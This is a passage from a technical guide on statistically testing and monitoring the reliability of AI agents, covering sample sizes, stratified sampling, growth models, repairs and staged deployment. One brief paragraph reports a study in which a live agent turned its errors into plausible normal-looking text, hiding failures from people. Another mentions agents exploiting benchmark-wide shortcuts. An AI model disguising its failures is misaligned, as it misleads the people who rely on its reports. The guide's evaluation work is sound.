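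The network also suggests using 70–80% of the items to tune prompts and settings and keeping the other 20–30% for the final evaluation. If the company kept a quarter, it would need about 1,700 requests to cover a 418-test plan. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of items usually matters more, so a buyer should set aside the requests its acceptance plan needs before giving any to the vendor for practice.

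When an agent fails the test, the vendor will usually repair it and ask for another attempt. Littlewood and Wright (1997) studied this problem in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, after a utility volunteered to test the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The utility had to show with 99% confidence that the software failed on fewer than one demand in 1,000. That takes 4,603 tests without a failure, or 6,636 with one failure.

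Repeating the same clean test after each repair doesn't count the earlier failures, so any software that sometimes works will eventually pass. The method seems strict because the earlier successes don't count either, but if repairs changed nothing, an agent with a failure probability of exactly 2.5% would have a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten separate 119-test trials.

Littlewood and Wright instead count all the demands since testing began. In the billing plan, one failure raises the required total from 119 to 188. The earlier that failure comes, the more tests the agent must then complete without another. It needs 158 more if it first fails on test 30, which exceeds the original 119, but only 78 more if it first fails on test 110.

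Their rule uses Bayesian probabilities, which describe what an assessor should believe given the results, regardless of when the tester planned to stop. The company's one-in-twenty guarantee, however, depends on the stopping plan. If the company extends the test to 188 after one failure and to 250 after two, an unrepaired agent at the limit will pass about 9% of the time. To keep the guarantee, a company has to choose one row of the table beforehand or use a sequential plan that accounts for the extra chances to pass. Littlewood and Wright's rule also assumes that a repair introduces no new fault.

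### Spreading tests across types of request

The acceptance table assumes simple random sampling, in which every test request is an independent draw from the operational profile. In 420 draws, the company would expect 21 account closures but could easily get 14 or 28. Proportional stratified sampling removes this variation. The company divides its requests into groups, called strata, and randomly draws exactly 294 routine questions, 105 disputes and 21 closures.

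It can also deliberately test some groups more heavily than their share of use, as long as it reweights the results. If group k makes up a share p_k of real demands, and the agent fails on f_k of its n_k tests, the estimated failure probability is

θ̂ = p₁f₁/n₁ + p₂f₂/n₂ + … + p_Kf_K/n_K

The variance of this estimate is the sum of p_k²θ_k(1 − θ_k)/n_k over the groups. For a fixed total number of tests, it is smallest when each n_k is proportional to

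p_k × √(θ_k(1 − θ_k))

A group therefore needs more tests if it is common or its outcomes are hard to predict. For the billing agent, this quantity is 0.070 for routine questions, 0.068 for disputes and 0.023 for closures, so the most efficient split of tests is about 43%, 42% and 14%.

| How the company splits 420 tests | Routine | Disputes | Closures | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | about 294 | about 105 | about 21 | 0.98 points |
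| Proportional | 294 | 105 | 21 | 0.92 points |
| Most efficient | 182 | 178 | 60 | 0.78 points |
| Equal numbers | 140 | 140 | 140 | 0.84 points |
| Fault-finding mix | 21 | 63 | 336 | 1.75 points |

The most efficient split cuts the variance by about a third compared with simple random sampling, so about 270 tests would be as precise as 420 random ones. The company cannot calculate this split exactly because it does not yet know the failure rates, but it can use a rough guess from a small trial, and even an equal split gets most of the benefit. The last row shows the mix an engineer might use to find faults, with 80% closures. Reweighting makes its estimate unbiased, but the estimate is very imprecise because only 21 routine questions represent 70% of real use.

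Suppose the agent fails on 2 of 182 routine questions, 14 of 178 disputes and 18 of 60 closures. It has failed on 8.1% of the tests, but the reweighted estimate is

0.70 × 2/182 + 0.25 × 14/178 + 0.05 × 18/60 = 4.2%

A company that reported 8.1% would nearly double the agent's true failure rate.

The best split for estimating a failure rate is not always the best for showing that the rate is low. If 119 tests drawn in proportion to use all pass, the company can claim an upper bound of 2.5% on the failure rate. Under the most efficient split, only 52 of the 119 tests are routine questions. Even if all 52 pass, the failure rate on routine questions could still be 5.6%, which would mean an overall rate of 3.9% even if the agent never failed on anything else. A company that expects few failures and wants to use the simple acceptance table should keep the real proportions. It can run extra tests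 on closures separately to check for severe failures.

### Importance sampling and missing groups

Importance sampling applies the same idea to individual requests. If a request has probability p in real use and the tester draws it with probability q, its result gets a weight of p/q. The estimate is

θ̂ = (w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … + w_nF_n) / n

where F is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. If the company draws disputes over old charges four times as often as they occur, each failure on one counts as a quarter of a failure. This makes the estimate more precise if these disputes cause many of the failures.

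If the company guesses wrong about which requests are likely to fail, importance sampling can make the estimate much worse. A request that the tester draws at a hundredth of its real rate has a weight of 100, so one failure on it in 420 tests would add 24 percentage points to the estimate. Most sets of 420 tests would include no such failure, and their estimates would be too low. The company can avoid this by never drawing any kind of request at much less than its real rate.

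The method also requires the company to know the weights. Suppose a tester invents 100 tricky requests and the agent fails on 20 of them. These failures add 0.02 percentage points to the overall failure rate if such requests make up 0.1% of real demands, but two points if they make up 10%. Without at least a range for that share, the company can report the 20 failures but cannot combine them with its other results.

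A group with no tests is worse still, because no weight can make up for missing results. If privacy rules keep all account closures out of the test, the billing agent's failures on routine questions and disputes contribute 2.7 percentage points and closures could add between zero and five, so its overall failure rate could be anywhere from 2.7% to 7.7%. Even an agent that never failed on the other types could not be shown to meet the 2.5% limit without evidence about closures.

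That problem arises only when a group cannot be selected. A simple random sample can miss a rare type by chance and still give a valid bound on the overall failure rate, because the calculation allows for such misses. For example, a type that makes up 0.5% of demands will be absent from about one in eight samples of 418 demands.

### Repeated runs and related tests

All these calculations treat the tests as independent. Five runs of the same dispute usually tell the company less than five different disputes, because an agent that misunderstands a dispute once may well misunderstand it again. If n tests fall into groups of m, and outcomes within a group have correlation r, they carry about as much information as

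n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent tests. If the correlation is 0, every run counts in full. If it is 1, each group counts as a single test. Suppose the company runs 100 disputes five times each, with a correlation of 0.8. Its 500 runs are worth about 119 independent tests.

GPT-6 Astra ran each of 50 desktop tasks five times. The correlation between runs of the same task was about 0.93, so the 250 runs give about as much information as 53 independent tests. Results from different requests can also be correlated, for example when the requests come from the same customer, when a language model wrote them as variations on one original, or when a single outage affects an afternoon of tests.

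If the agent passes every run, the company cannot estimate how correlated runs of the same dispute are, because the outcomes do not vary. The safest approach is then to count each dispute once. With no failures in 100 disputes, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3.0%, which is above the company's limit. Counting all 500 runs as independent would give a bound of 0.6%.

When there are some failures, the company can calculate the interval with a cluster bootstrap, which the recruitment site Indeed (2026) recommends on its engineering blog. A program repeatedly draws requests at random from the test, with replacement, and keeps all the runs of each request together. It calculates the failure rate for each new sample, and the middle 95% of these rates form the interval. This method doesn't require an estimate of the correlation between runs of the same request. It doesn't work when there are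 no failures, because every new sample also has a failure rate of zero.

Indeed suggests three or five runs per request if the tester can afford them, and a small trial to check whether the extra runs are worth the cost. If the total number of runs is fixed, using a new request each time gives the most precise estimate. Five runs of one request are worth 2.8 independent tests if the correlation between their results is 0.2, and only 1.2 if it is 0.8. Repetition makes more sense when preparing a request costs far more than running it.

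The right calculation also depends on what the tester wants to know. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as a sample from a larger, unseen population. Keller and colleagues' intervals are broader for accuracy on the wider population than for accuracy on the benchmark's own questions, because another set of questions might have been easier or harder. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark but not on the population it represents. A buyer needs the broader interval because customers will send new requests.

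Keller and colleagues also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on two kinds of reasoning task, one about simple tables and the other about whether an argument was logically valid. Performance varied more from question to question on the table task, while the models were less consistent on the logic task when they repeated the same question. More runs per question would therefore help most on the logic task, whereas the table task needs a larger set of questions.

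### Nine substances and 267 calls

A November 2026 study by Tunctürk and colleagues shows how much the unit of counting can matter. The researchers tested whether three models voting on a chemical's hazard statements are more reliable than one. They gave nine substances to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, ten times each. They excluded three calls because of server errors, leaving 267. They put the effective sample size somewhere between 9, the number of substances, and 267, the number of calls.

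Gemini failed in seven runs, all on one substance. Qwen failed in 30 runs and GPT-5-mini in none. The voting program kept each statement that a majority of the models had reported. It produced one wrong answer in 90 votes and corrected 36 of the 37 individual failures. The wrong answer came after a server error had removed Gemini's answer. With only two models left, both had to report a statement for the program to keep it, and one had omitted a statement.

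The researchers calculated a range of failure probabilities for each system under many starting assumptions, once counting every call as a separate test and once counting each substance as a single test.

| System | Every call counts | Each substance counts once |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0.05% to 3.6% | 0.4% to 33.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 8.2% to 12.6% | 11.9% to 41.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 33.9% to 37.7% | 32.7% to 56.4% |
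| Vote of all three | 1.2% to 5.0% | 11.6% to 40.1% |

If every call counts, voting is clearly better than using Qwen or Gemini alone, but not clearly better than GPT-5-mini. If each substance counts once, the ranges overlap too much to tell whether voting is better than the best single model. In the last range, a substance counts as failed if the vote was ever wrong about it. If a substance fails only when most of its votes are wrong, the range is 0.4% to 32.2%.

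The failures support the more cautious count of nine independent tests rather than 90. All 30 of Qwen's failures came from three substances that it got wrong every time, and Gemini's were also clustered. For GPT-5-mini, the simple zero-failure formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3.3% with 90 independent tests but 28% with nine. Even 28% is not a proper confidence bound for chemicals in general, because the researchers had not chosen the nine substances at random.

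When models vote, the program that combines their answers can fail, and adding models does not reduce that risk. Tunctürk and colleagues calculated that if this program failed on 5% of demands, voting would lose most of its advantage over Gemini alone. They recommend comparing a voting system with its best single model, because a company that decides against voting would presumably use that model.

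### When more tasks stop helping

Testing with more requests reduces only the uncertainty that comes from the choice of requests. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed 30,859 agent runs from 22 benchmarks to find out how much rankings depend on other conditions, especially the software that connects a model to its tools. They scored reliability from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the ranking would not change under new conditions of the same kind.

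Rankings of complete systems, each consisting of a model and its software, had reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99. Rankings of the models alone ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, because some models gained more than others from particular software. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a benchmark's model ranking would approach

V_M / (V_M + V_MA/a)

V_M is the variance from lasting differences between models, V_MA is the variance from how well particular models and software suit each other, and a is the number of software packages in the test. If the two variances are equal and the test uses two packages, reliability cannot exceed 0.67. Hardy and colleagues found that adding unlimited similar tasks to the benchmarks they studied would raise reliability by at most about 0.10.

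Adding more tasks therefore cannot make up for testing a model in different software from the product the buyer will use. Reliability in this study describes how stable the ranking of agents is, so a high value does not mean that an agent rarely fails. For example, two agents that fail on 20% and 40% of demands can have a perfectly stable ranking.

### Failures too rare to test

The number of tests needed becomes a serious obstacle when the company sets a separate limit for severe failures, such as closing the wrong account. To show with 95% confidence that these happen on fewer than one demand in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 tests without a severe failure. A limit ten times lower requires ten times as many tests.

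Butler and Finelli applied this reasoning to aircraft software whose probability of failing on a ten-hour flight had to be one in a billion. Such software would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing, so waiting for one failure would take over a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000. They acknowledged that some systems are easier to test because their inputs arrive rarely and a computer can run through them quickly. A billing agent has some of this advantage because the company can run thousands of copies at once. But the company still has to find 30,000 different requests, prepare the account data for each and judge the results.

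Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should expect after a system has run without failing. If the observer starts with no useful knowledge and the system has run for t₀ hours, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for a given time without failing therefore has an even chance of failing before it doubles that time. For separate demands, if every failure probability is equally plausible at the start, 119 clean tests give an even chance that the next 120 demands will all succeed. A system can pass its acceptance test without a failure and still fail in its first week of service.

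Combining several systems does not remove the problem, because their failures may not be independent. If three programs each failed once in a million uses, independently of one another, a majority vote among them would fail about three times in a trillion uses. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. AI models may also share prompts and training data.

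Joint failures can be frequent enough to matter but too rare to appear in a test. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each program fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. Someone who then assumed the programs fail independently would estimate the system's failure rate at about three failures in 100 million hours, which is more than 300 times too low.

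### What other evidence can add

A buyer usually knows more about an agent than its test results. The vendor may have sold reliable agents before, and engineers may have checked parts of the system mathematically. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that such evidence helps but doubted that it could justify extreme claims. If a vendor's last ten products all met their targets and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will meet its target is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%. That is encouraging for an ordinary purchase, but the remaining 8% chance of a miss is far above one in a billion. They also warned that the new product may differ from the old ones in some important way. A mathematical proof has a similar limit, they noted, because it applies to a formal description that may not match the actual software or its surroundings.

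*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) makes it less difficult to combine such evidence with tests by requiring only one stated belief. For example, an expert might be 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 2,000. The method assumes the worst distribution of failure probabilities that fits this belief. Before any tests, the expert can claim only that the next demand has at most a 1.05% chance of failing. After 50 tests without a failure, that figure falls to 0.057%, close to the original one in 2,000 (0.05%).

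No number of clean tests can make the claim stronger than one in 2,000 unless the expert also gives some probability that the system has no faults. Bishop and colleagues think giving such a probability can be reasonable for a simple system with a formal proof. It would be hard to defend for an agent built on a language model.

The method takes the company's belief as given and assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose the billing company is 90% confident that an agent fails on fewer than 2% of demands. Under the worst distribution that fits this belief, ten tests without a failure bring the chance of failure on the next demand down to 2.4%. But the billing agent, which fails on 4.2% of demands, would pass ten tests 65% of the time. If the 90% came from the vendor's sales presentation, the company would have accepted the agent mostly because of that presentation. The belief should come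 from evidence that the vendor did not select, and the company should write it down before the test. The 2.4% figure also would not satisfy the company's existing rule, which concerns an upper confidence bound rather than the chance that the next demand fails.

Sometimes the buyer can lower the reliability it needs to prove. Bishop and colleagues describe the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain in the early 1990s. Its protection software was originally supposed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could also shut the reactor down. Representative testing after licensing supported the one-in-1,000 figure with high confidence.

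The billing company could do something similar by having a clerk confirm every account closure before it takes effect. If the clerk catches nine in ten of the agent's wrong closures, the agent can make ten times as many without more of them reaching customers. The company would then need about 3,000 clean tests instead of 30,000 to support its limit of one in 10,000, if wrong closures are the only severe failures it is counting. It would have to measure how often the clerk catches the agent's own mistakes, because a request that confuses the agent may also confuse the clerk.

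## How to track reliability while the agent is being fixed

An upper confidence bound applies to one version of an agent, but the version keeps changing while the vendor repairs failures. During that time, the company wants to know whether the failure rate is falling and when an acceptance test would be worth paying for. For conventional software, engineers often answer these questions with reliability growth models, which fit a curve to past failures and extend it to predict future ones. Several of the assumptions behind these models don't hold for agents.

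### What a growth model predicts

In the simplest procedure Littlewood and Strigini describe, a tester runs a program until it fails, an engineer tries to remove the cause, and the tester runs it again until the next failure. A model then uses the lengths of the failure-free runs to estimate the current failure rate and predict how it will change. Most models assume that every repair works, or at least that setbacks average out. They also assume that the tests resemble real use and that future failures will follow the same pattern as past ones.

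In the model that Goel and Okumoto published in 1979, the failure rate after t tasks is

a × b × e^(−bt)

Here a is the number of faults the program is expected to start with, and b is the chance that each remaining fault causes a failure on the next task. With a = 100 and b = 0.001, the program starts with 0.1 failures per task. After 1,000 tasks, about 37 faults remain and the rate is 0.037. After 3,000 tasks, about five remain and the rate is 0.005.

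Every fault in that model is equally likely to cause a failure, so each repair lowers the rate by the same amount. Musa and Okumoto's model of 1984 has no fixed number of faults, and later repairs help less than earlier ones. Its failure rate is

L / (1 + L × c × t)

L is the failure rate at the start, t is again the number of tasks, and c is roughly the fraction by which each failure and its repair lower the failure rate. If L is 0.1 and c is 0.0172, each repair removes about 1.7% of the remaining failure rate.

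| Tasks completed | Goel-Okumoto, failures per task | Musa-Okumoto, failures per task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| 3,000 | 0.005 | 0.016 |
| 10,000 | 0.000005 | 0.0055 |

After 1,000 tasks, a developer could hardly tell which model was right. The first predicts 63 failures by then and the second 58, a difference smaller than ordinary random variation. But the first predicts that the failure rate will fall to 0.005 per task after about 3,000 tasks, and the second after about 11,000.

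### Why later repairs help less

Littlewood and Strigini show how progress slowed during tests of a military command-and-control system. They used a growth model to estimate the mean time to the next failure at several points.

| Failures so far | Total testing time | Estimated mean time to failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

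Between the first row and the last, the mean time to failure rose less than fourfold while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Another 1,000 units of testing added about 15 units to the mean time to failure early on, but about nine between the 100th and 130th failures. These figures come from one program analysed with one model, but Littlewood and Strigini say they had consistently seen the same pattern in their own work.

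Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so engineers repair them first. For example, a program might have one fault that causes a failure in every 100 tasks and a hundred others that each cause one in every 100,000. The frequent fault will probably appear within a few hundred tasks, and repairing it removes 91% of the failures. The other faults together cause one failure per 1,000 tasks, so each further repair takes about 1,000 tasks of testing at first and removes only 1% of the remaining failures.

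Real programs can be even more uneven. In data on large IBM systems that E. N. Adams published in 1984, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Repairing a hundred of these would prevent about one failure every fifty years on a single machine. A count of repaired faults is therefore a poor measure of reliability without an estimate of how often each would have caused a failure.

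### Checking a model's past predictions

No reliability growth model is accurate for every program, and Littlewood and Strigini say there is no way to know in advance which will suit a particular one. They recommend applying several models to the same failures and checking how well each would have predicted them. Each prediction must use only the failures that happened before it, because fitting a model to all the data doesn't test its predictions.

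Strigini and Littlewood include two such checks in their guidelines. The first, the u-plot, shows whether predictions are consistently optimistic or pessimistic. Before each failure, the model assigns a probability to every possible waiting time. If the predicted average wait is 50 tasks, for example, the predicted chance of a failure within 35 is typically about 50%. Over many predictions, about half the failures should arrive before this 50% point, a quarter before the 25% point, and so on. If 15 of the last 20 failures came before the 50% point, the model has probably been too optimistic, because with an accurate model 15 or more would come that early only about 2% of the time. The tester can use the pattern of errors to recalibrate later predictions.

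The second check, the prequential likelihood ratio, compares two models by the probability each gave in advance to what happened. Suppose one model predicted an average of 50 tasks before the next failure, another predicted 100, and the failure came after 30. The first model gave that outcome about 1.5 times the probability that the second did. The tester multiplies these ratios over many failures, and a product that keeps growing is evidence that the first model predicts better.

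A good record justifies trust only while conditions stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini describe reliability growth models as sophisticated extrapolation and warn that a curve fitted in one environment cannot predict reliability in another. The billing company therefore can't use a curve the vendor fitted to another customer's data.

Testers also have to keep judging runs the same way. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) notes that cheaper computing has made very long tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the oracle, which decides whether a run passed, now matter more. Suppose an agent always fails on 4% of demands, but its model judge misses 20% of failures in the first month and 50% in the third. The reported failure rate will fall from 3.2% to 2.0% even though the agent hasn't improved.

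### Which kind of testing leaves the better product

Failures from deliberately hard tests cannot be used to draw a growth curve for real use. Frankl and colleagues point out that when testers don't choose cases by the operational profile, the failure rate in the tests need not be related to the rate in service. For example, the billing agent failed about 25% of the engineer's test of 80 closures, 15 disputes and 5 routine questions. If repairs cut its failure rate on closures from 30% to 5%, its failure rate on this test falls to about 5%, an improvement of almost four-fifths. In real use, its failure rate falls only from 4.2% to just under 3%.

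Hard tests may still be the best way to improve the agent. Frankl and colleagues compared the two approaches by the failure probability that remains after testing and repair. In their simplest case, a program has a single group of inputs on which it fails. Real use hits this group with probability q, and a fault-finding test hits it with probability d. After T tests, the expected failure probability is

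q(1 − q)ᵀ for usage-based tests, and q(1 − d)ᵀ for fault-finding tests

Fault-finding therefore makes the program more reliable than usage-based testing does whenever d is greater than q. If fault-finding tests take more resources, so that the tester can run only T_D of them instead of T_R usage-based ones, fault-finding is better when d × T_D is greater than q × T_R, as long as d and q are small.

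If closures make up 5% of all demands and the billing agent fails on 4% of them because of one mistake in its instructions, the mistake affects only 0.2% of all demands. A hundred tests drawn from real use would have an 82% chance of missing it, compared with 2% for a hundred tests of closures. Testing closures is the better way to find it unless each closure test costs more than 20 times as much as an ordinary one.

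The comparison can go the other way when there are several faults. Suppose one fault affects 2% of real demands but only 0.5% of fault-finding tests, while another affects 0.01% of real demands and 20% of fault-finding tests. A hundred fault-finding tests will almost certainly reveal a failure, but usually one caused by the second, trivial fault, so the expected failure probability after repair is 1.2%. A hundred usage-based tests have only an 87% chance of revealing a failure, but the expected failure probability after repair is under 0.3%.

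Which of these cases applies depends on the engineer's guess about where the agent is weak. Usage-based testing needs no such guess, because it tends to find the most frequent failures first. But if the agent rarely fails, usage-based tests will seldom find anything to fix. Frankl and colleagues conclude that fault-finding is then the only realistic way to improve the program further, although it cannot show that the program is reliable enough. A sensible vendor would probably start with usage-based tests, move to fault-finding as failures become rare, and use a random sample for the final measurement.

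Their analysis assumes that testers notice every failure and that each repair works without causing new failures. Growth models usually make similar assumptions, and these are the hardest to defend for an agent.

### Repairs that break something else

Goel and Okumoto's formula starts from the number of faults in a program, but Frankl and colleagues doubt that even ordinary software has a definite number. Two programmers can fix the same failure with different changes, and each change may affect different other inputs. This problem is worse for agents because every instruction can influence every request. To stop the billing agent from closing the wrong account, an engineer might rewrite an instruction, add a confirmation step or remove a tool. Any of these changes would prevent that failure, but it could also change how the agent handles disputes.

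*HarnessX* (2026) shows how such changes can interact. The researchers used a language model to improve an agent's harness, meaning the instructions, tools and control software around the agent's own model. On simulated telecom tasks, the language model repeatedly added reminder rules. Over the first five additions, compliance rose from 89.5% to 100%, then fell to 94.7%. A sixth reminder conflicted with earlier ones and cut compliance to 80.7%. Two rounds later, the system identified the problem and replaced the reminders.

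The system was supposed to prevent this by rejecting any change that made a previously solved task fail, but it counted a task as solved if either of two attempts succeeded. A task whose success rate drops from 95% to 70% will still pass that check 91% of the time, so many small losses can get through. On 103 general-assistant tasks, a single shared harness scored 73.8% at best, no higher than at the start, and had dropped to 49.5% after 15 rounds.

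A repair can also be right for one type of work and wrong for another. *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?* (2026) describes a coding agent that had to learn to write tests for known faults. Its revised harness included instructions to repair the code temporarily, check that the new test passed, and then undo the repair. Those instructions suit a job that asks only for tests, but if the customer wanted working code, the agent would be removing the fix they needed. In *EvoHarnessBench* (2026), the worst loss on earlier tasks ranged from 4.0% to 34.7% across three kinds of harness change. The paper recommends measuring new gains and the retention of old abilities separately, because an overall score can rise while either gets worse.

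Littlewood and Strigini had already identified this gap in growth models. It is fairly easy to model the chance that a repair does nothing, but the chance that it introduces a new fault seemed much harder to model, and researchers had barely studied it. They warned that safety-critical projects cannot ignore this risk, because a bad repair can do unlimited damage. Even modest damage can cancel all progress. If each change removes 0.1 percentage points of failures, but one change in five adds 0.5 points of new ones, the failure rate will not fall on average, even though the vendor can truthfully mark every reported failure as repaired.

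Confirming that a repair has worked is also difficult. According to *Chronicle* (2026), running an agent again rarely reproduces the steps that led to a failure, because the model's output varies and the data it reads may have changed. If the agent originally failed on a request 30% of the time, a single rerun would succeed 70% of the time even if the repair did nothing. It takes nine reruns to bring the chance that they would all succeed without a repair below 5%. *Chronicle* proposes replaying the recorded run up to a chosen point and changing only one component, which separates the effect of the repair from luck on that request. This method cannot show how the repair affects other requests.

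### New models and familiar tests

A new underlying model can change which failures occur. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, recorded 118 failures by agents that maintained one person's files over about six weeks, then replayed five of them with and without their repairs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed four of the five tasks. On three of those, the old failure did not occur even without the repair. On the fourth, it returned in all three runs without the repair, but an automatic check prevented it in both completed runs with the repair.

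These are small numbers, and the original failures occurred with other models, so part of the difference may not come from progress between versions. They still show why a growth curve should not continue across a model change. The curve would combine two different products, since some repaired faults may no longer matter and the new model may have faults that the old one never had.

The same record shows that failure counts depend on how hard people look for failures. Thirty-five of the 118 entries came from two audits on a single day. A growth curve would show a sudden collapse in reliability that day, although only the amount of searching had changed. Thirty-nine failures came back after a fix, eight did not, and the outcome of the other 71 was unknown. But the recurrence rate is weak evidence of how well repairs work, because 57 of the fixes only corrected the affected file and left the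 agents' rules and checks unchanged.

Missed failures distort the curve in the opposite direction. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of eight weeks of incidents in a live agent system, describes errors that the agent turned into plausible text, so people saw a normal-looking answer instead of an alarm. If repairs remove crashes but leave such errors, reported failures will fall faster than actual failures.

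Repairs may also help only with the cases that prompted them, as when a vendor tunes an agent to the requests in a pilot. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested this with 89 command-line tasks. They let a system revise the harness using 45 tasks, used ten to choose the best version, and kept 34 for the final test. Across three models, the average success rate on those 34 was 63.2% both before and after the revisions. With only 34 tasks, each run twice, the test could have missed a gain of a few points, but it showed no sign of a large one.

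The same researchers did find large gains when the system adapted the harness separately to each of 25 unfamiliar games. Claude Opus 4.8's average score rose from 43.3 to 77.5. However, they measured the gain on the same games the system had adapted to, so the result does not show that the improvements would carry over to other games.

New tasks can be too similar to the old ones to show whether a repair worked. *Bad Genius* (2026) distinguishes shortcuts that work on one task from shortcuts that work across a whole benchmark because the tasks share a format. The second kind also works on held-out tasks from that benchmark. If one employee wrote all the billing company's test disputes and always mentioned the wrong charge first, the repaired agent could rely on that habit and still pass a new set by the same employee. Requests drawn from recent customer records would be a better test.

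### Growth models applied to AI systems

In their September 2026 review, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie count retraining a model, changing its policies and tightening its permissions as repairs in a reliability growth model. Their best field evidence comes from their analysis of 479 disengagements, in which a driverless car left autonomous mode, during tests on California roads between December 2017 and November 2019.

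| Company | Disengagements per 1,000 miles | Estimated change per month |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 0.083 | −2.1% |
| Cruise | 0.120 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 0.225 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 0.593 | +0.8% |

Only Cruise and Pony AI showed a clear improvement. Waymo's decline looked borderline significant under the usual assumption that events are independent, but its monthly counts varied about twice as much as that assumption allows. After a correction for this extra variation, the decline was indistinguishable from no change. Comparing the companies also required dividing by miles, because raw totals would have ranked them differently.

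Even the clear trends have more than one possible explanation. A company can reduce disengagements by improving its software or by choosing easier roads. A disengagement is also not the same as a crash. The data mix successive versions of the software, so the trends describe each company's test programme over two years rather than the reliability of any one version.

The review also covers a laboratory study in which researchers attacked an image classifier with distorted images, retrained it and fitted growth models to its mistakes. The growth models fitted better when they included the type and strength of the attack. Accuracy sometimes fell during retraining before recovering, which a simple growth curve would not predict. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025) applies growth models, including Musa and Okumoto's, to outages of machine-learning services. An outage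 is easier to recognise than a wrong answer, so that work avoids one of the main difficulties with agents.

Nobody can say how accurately a growth model predicts the effect of repairs on a language-model agent in service without field records that combine failures with the amount of work done and the changes made. Pan and colleagues found no long-running record of this kind for agents. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* derives Goel and Okumoto's formula as an approximation for agent runs in which failures are rare, but it models the steps within runs of an unchanged agent rather than a history of repairs.

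### Tracking repairs without relying on the curve

The billing company can still use a growth curve for planning while the model, tools, mix of requests and oracle stay the same. If the agent is tested on a random sample of 200 requests each week and the failure rate barely changes over two months of repairs, the vendor probably needs a different approach. If the rate is falling, the company can use the curve to help decide when to pay for an acceptance test. It should fit several growth models and treat differences between their forecasts as part of the uncertainty.

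Weekly samples are too small to judge individual repairs. Detecting a fall from 4.2% to 2.1% with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 1,080 requests per version if each version is tested on different requests. Running the old and new versions on the same fresh requests usually takes fewer requests and also shows what the repair has broken.

| Result on 1,000 fresh requests | New version succeeds | New version fails |
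|---|---|---|
| Old version succeeds | 948 | 10 |
| Old version fails | 30 | 12 |

Here the failure rate falls from 4.2% to 2.2%. A test of only the 42 old failures would have shown the 30 successes and missed the 10 new failures. Some results would differ between two runs of the same version, but these differences should be about equally common in both directions. A split of 30 to 10 is therefore strong evidence of a real improvement. The improvement isn't enough to accept the agent, because the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, given 22 failures in 1,000, is about 3.1%, above the company's 2.5% limit.

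Once the vendor has used these requests to make further repairs, the company can keep them as regression tests, which check that old abilities still work. It should run each test several times and compare success rates, rather than check whether at least one attempt succeeded. To estimate the failure rate again, the company needs a fresh sample of requests.

Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every change and retesting the affected parts. When all requests share one set of instructions, it may be impossible to tell which parts a change affects, so the fresh sample should cover every type of request. The vendor can reduce the risk of a change affecting other types of request by keeping separate instructions for routine questions, disputes and closures. In the *HarnessX* experiment, a version with separate harnesses for different groups of tasks reached 87.4% and did not decline by the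 end. The system was tuned on those same tasks, so the result is better evidence for separation than for performance on new work.

When the underlying model changes, the company should start a new curve and repeat the acceptance test. It can also check which old repairs the new model still needs. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi suggests recording the model version that made each rule necessary and, after an upgrade, replaying the original failure without the rule. The 30 replays in that study took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. Three replays without a failure are too few to justify removing a rule that prevents wrongly closed accounts, but they can help identify rules about tone or formatting that the agent no longer needs.

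## How to check test results against live use

An acceptance test predicts how often an agent will fail in service. The buyer can check that prediction only by watching the agent handle real work. Suppose the vendor has halved the billing agent's failure rate on every type of request, to 0.5% for routine questions, 4% for disputes and 15% for closures. With the expected mix, the agent should fail on 2.1% of requests. It has passed a large acceptance test, and the company is ready to put it into service.

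### From shadow runs to random audits

The company can give the agent more freedom in stages. In a shadow run, the agent receives real requests while a clerk does the work, and the software blocks the agent's replies and refunds. In supervised use, a clerk approves or corrects each action the agent proposes. The company can then let the agent handle a random share of enquiries alone and audit a random sample of finished cases for as long as the agent is in service.

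| Method | What the company sees | What stays hidden | Who bears the cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | The agent's proposals beside the clerk's decisions | How customers would have reacted to the agent | The company, which pays for the work twice |
| Supervised use | Proposals, corrections and customers' reactions | Mistakes the clerk misses | The company for corrections, customers for missed mistakes |
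| Random share of traffic | Whole cases, beside similar cases that clerks handled | Failures that nobody notices | Customers in that share, and the company if it compensates them |
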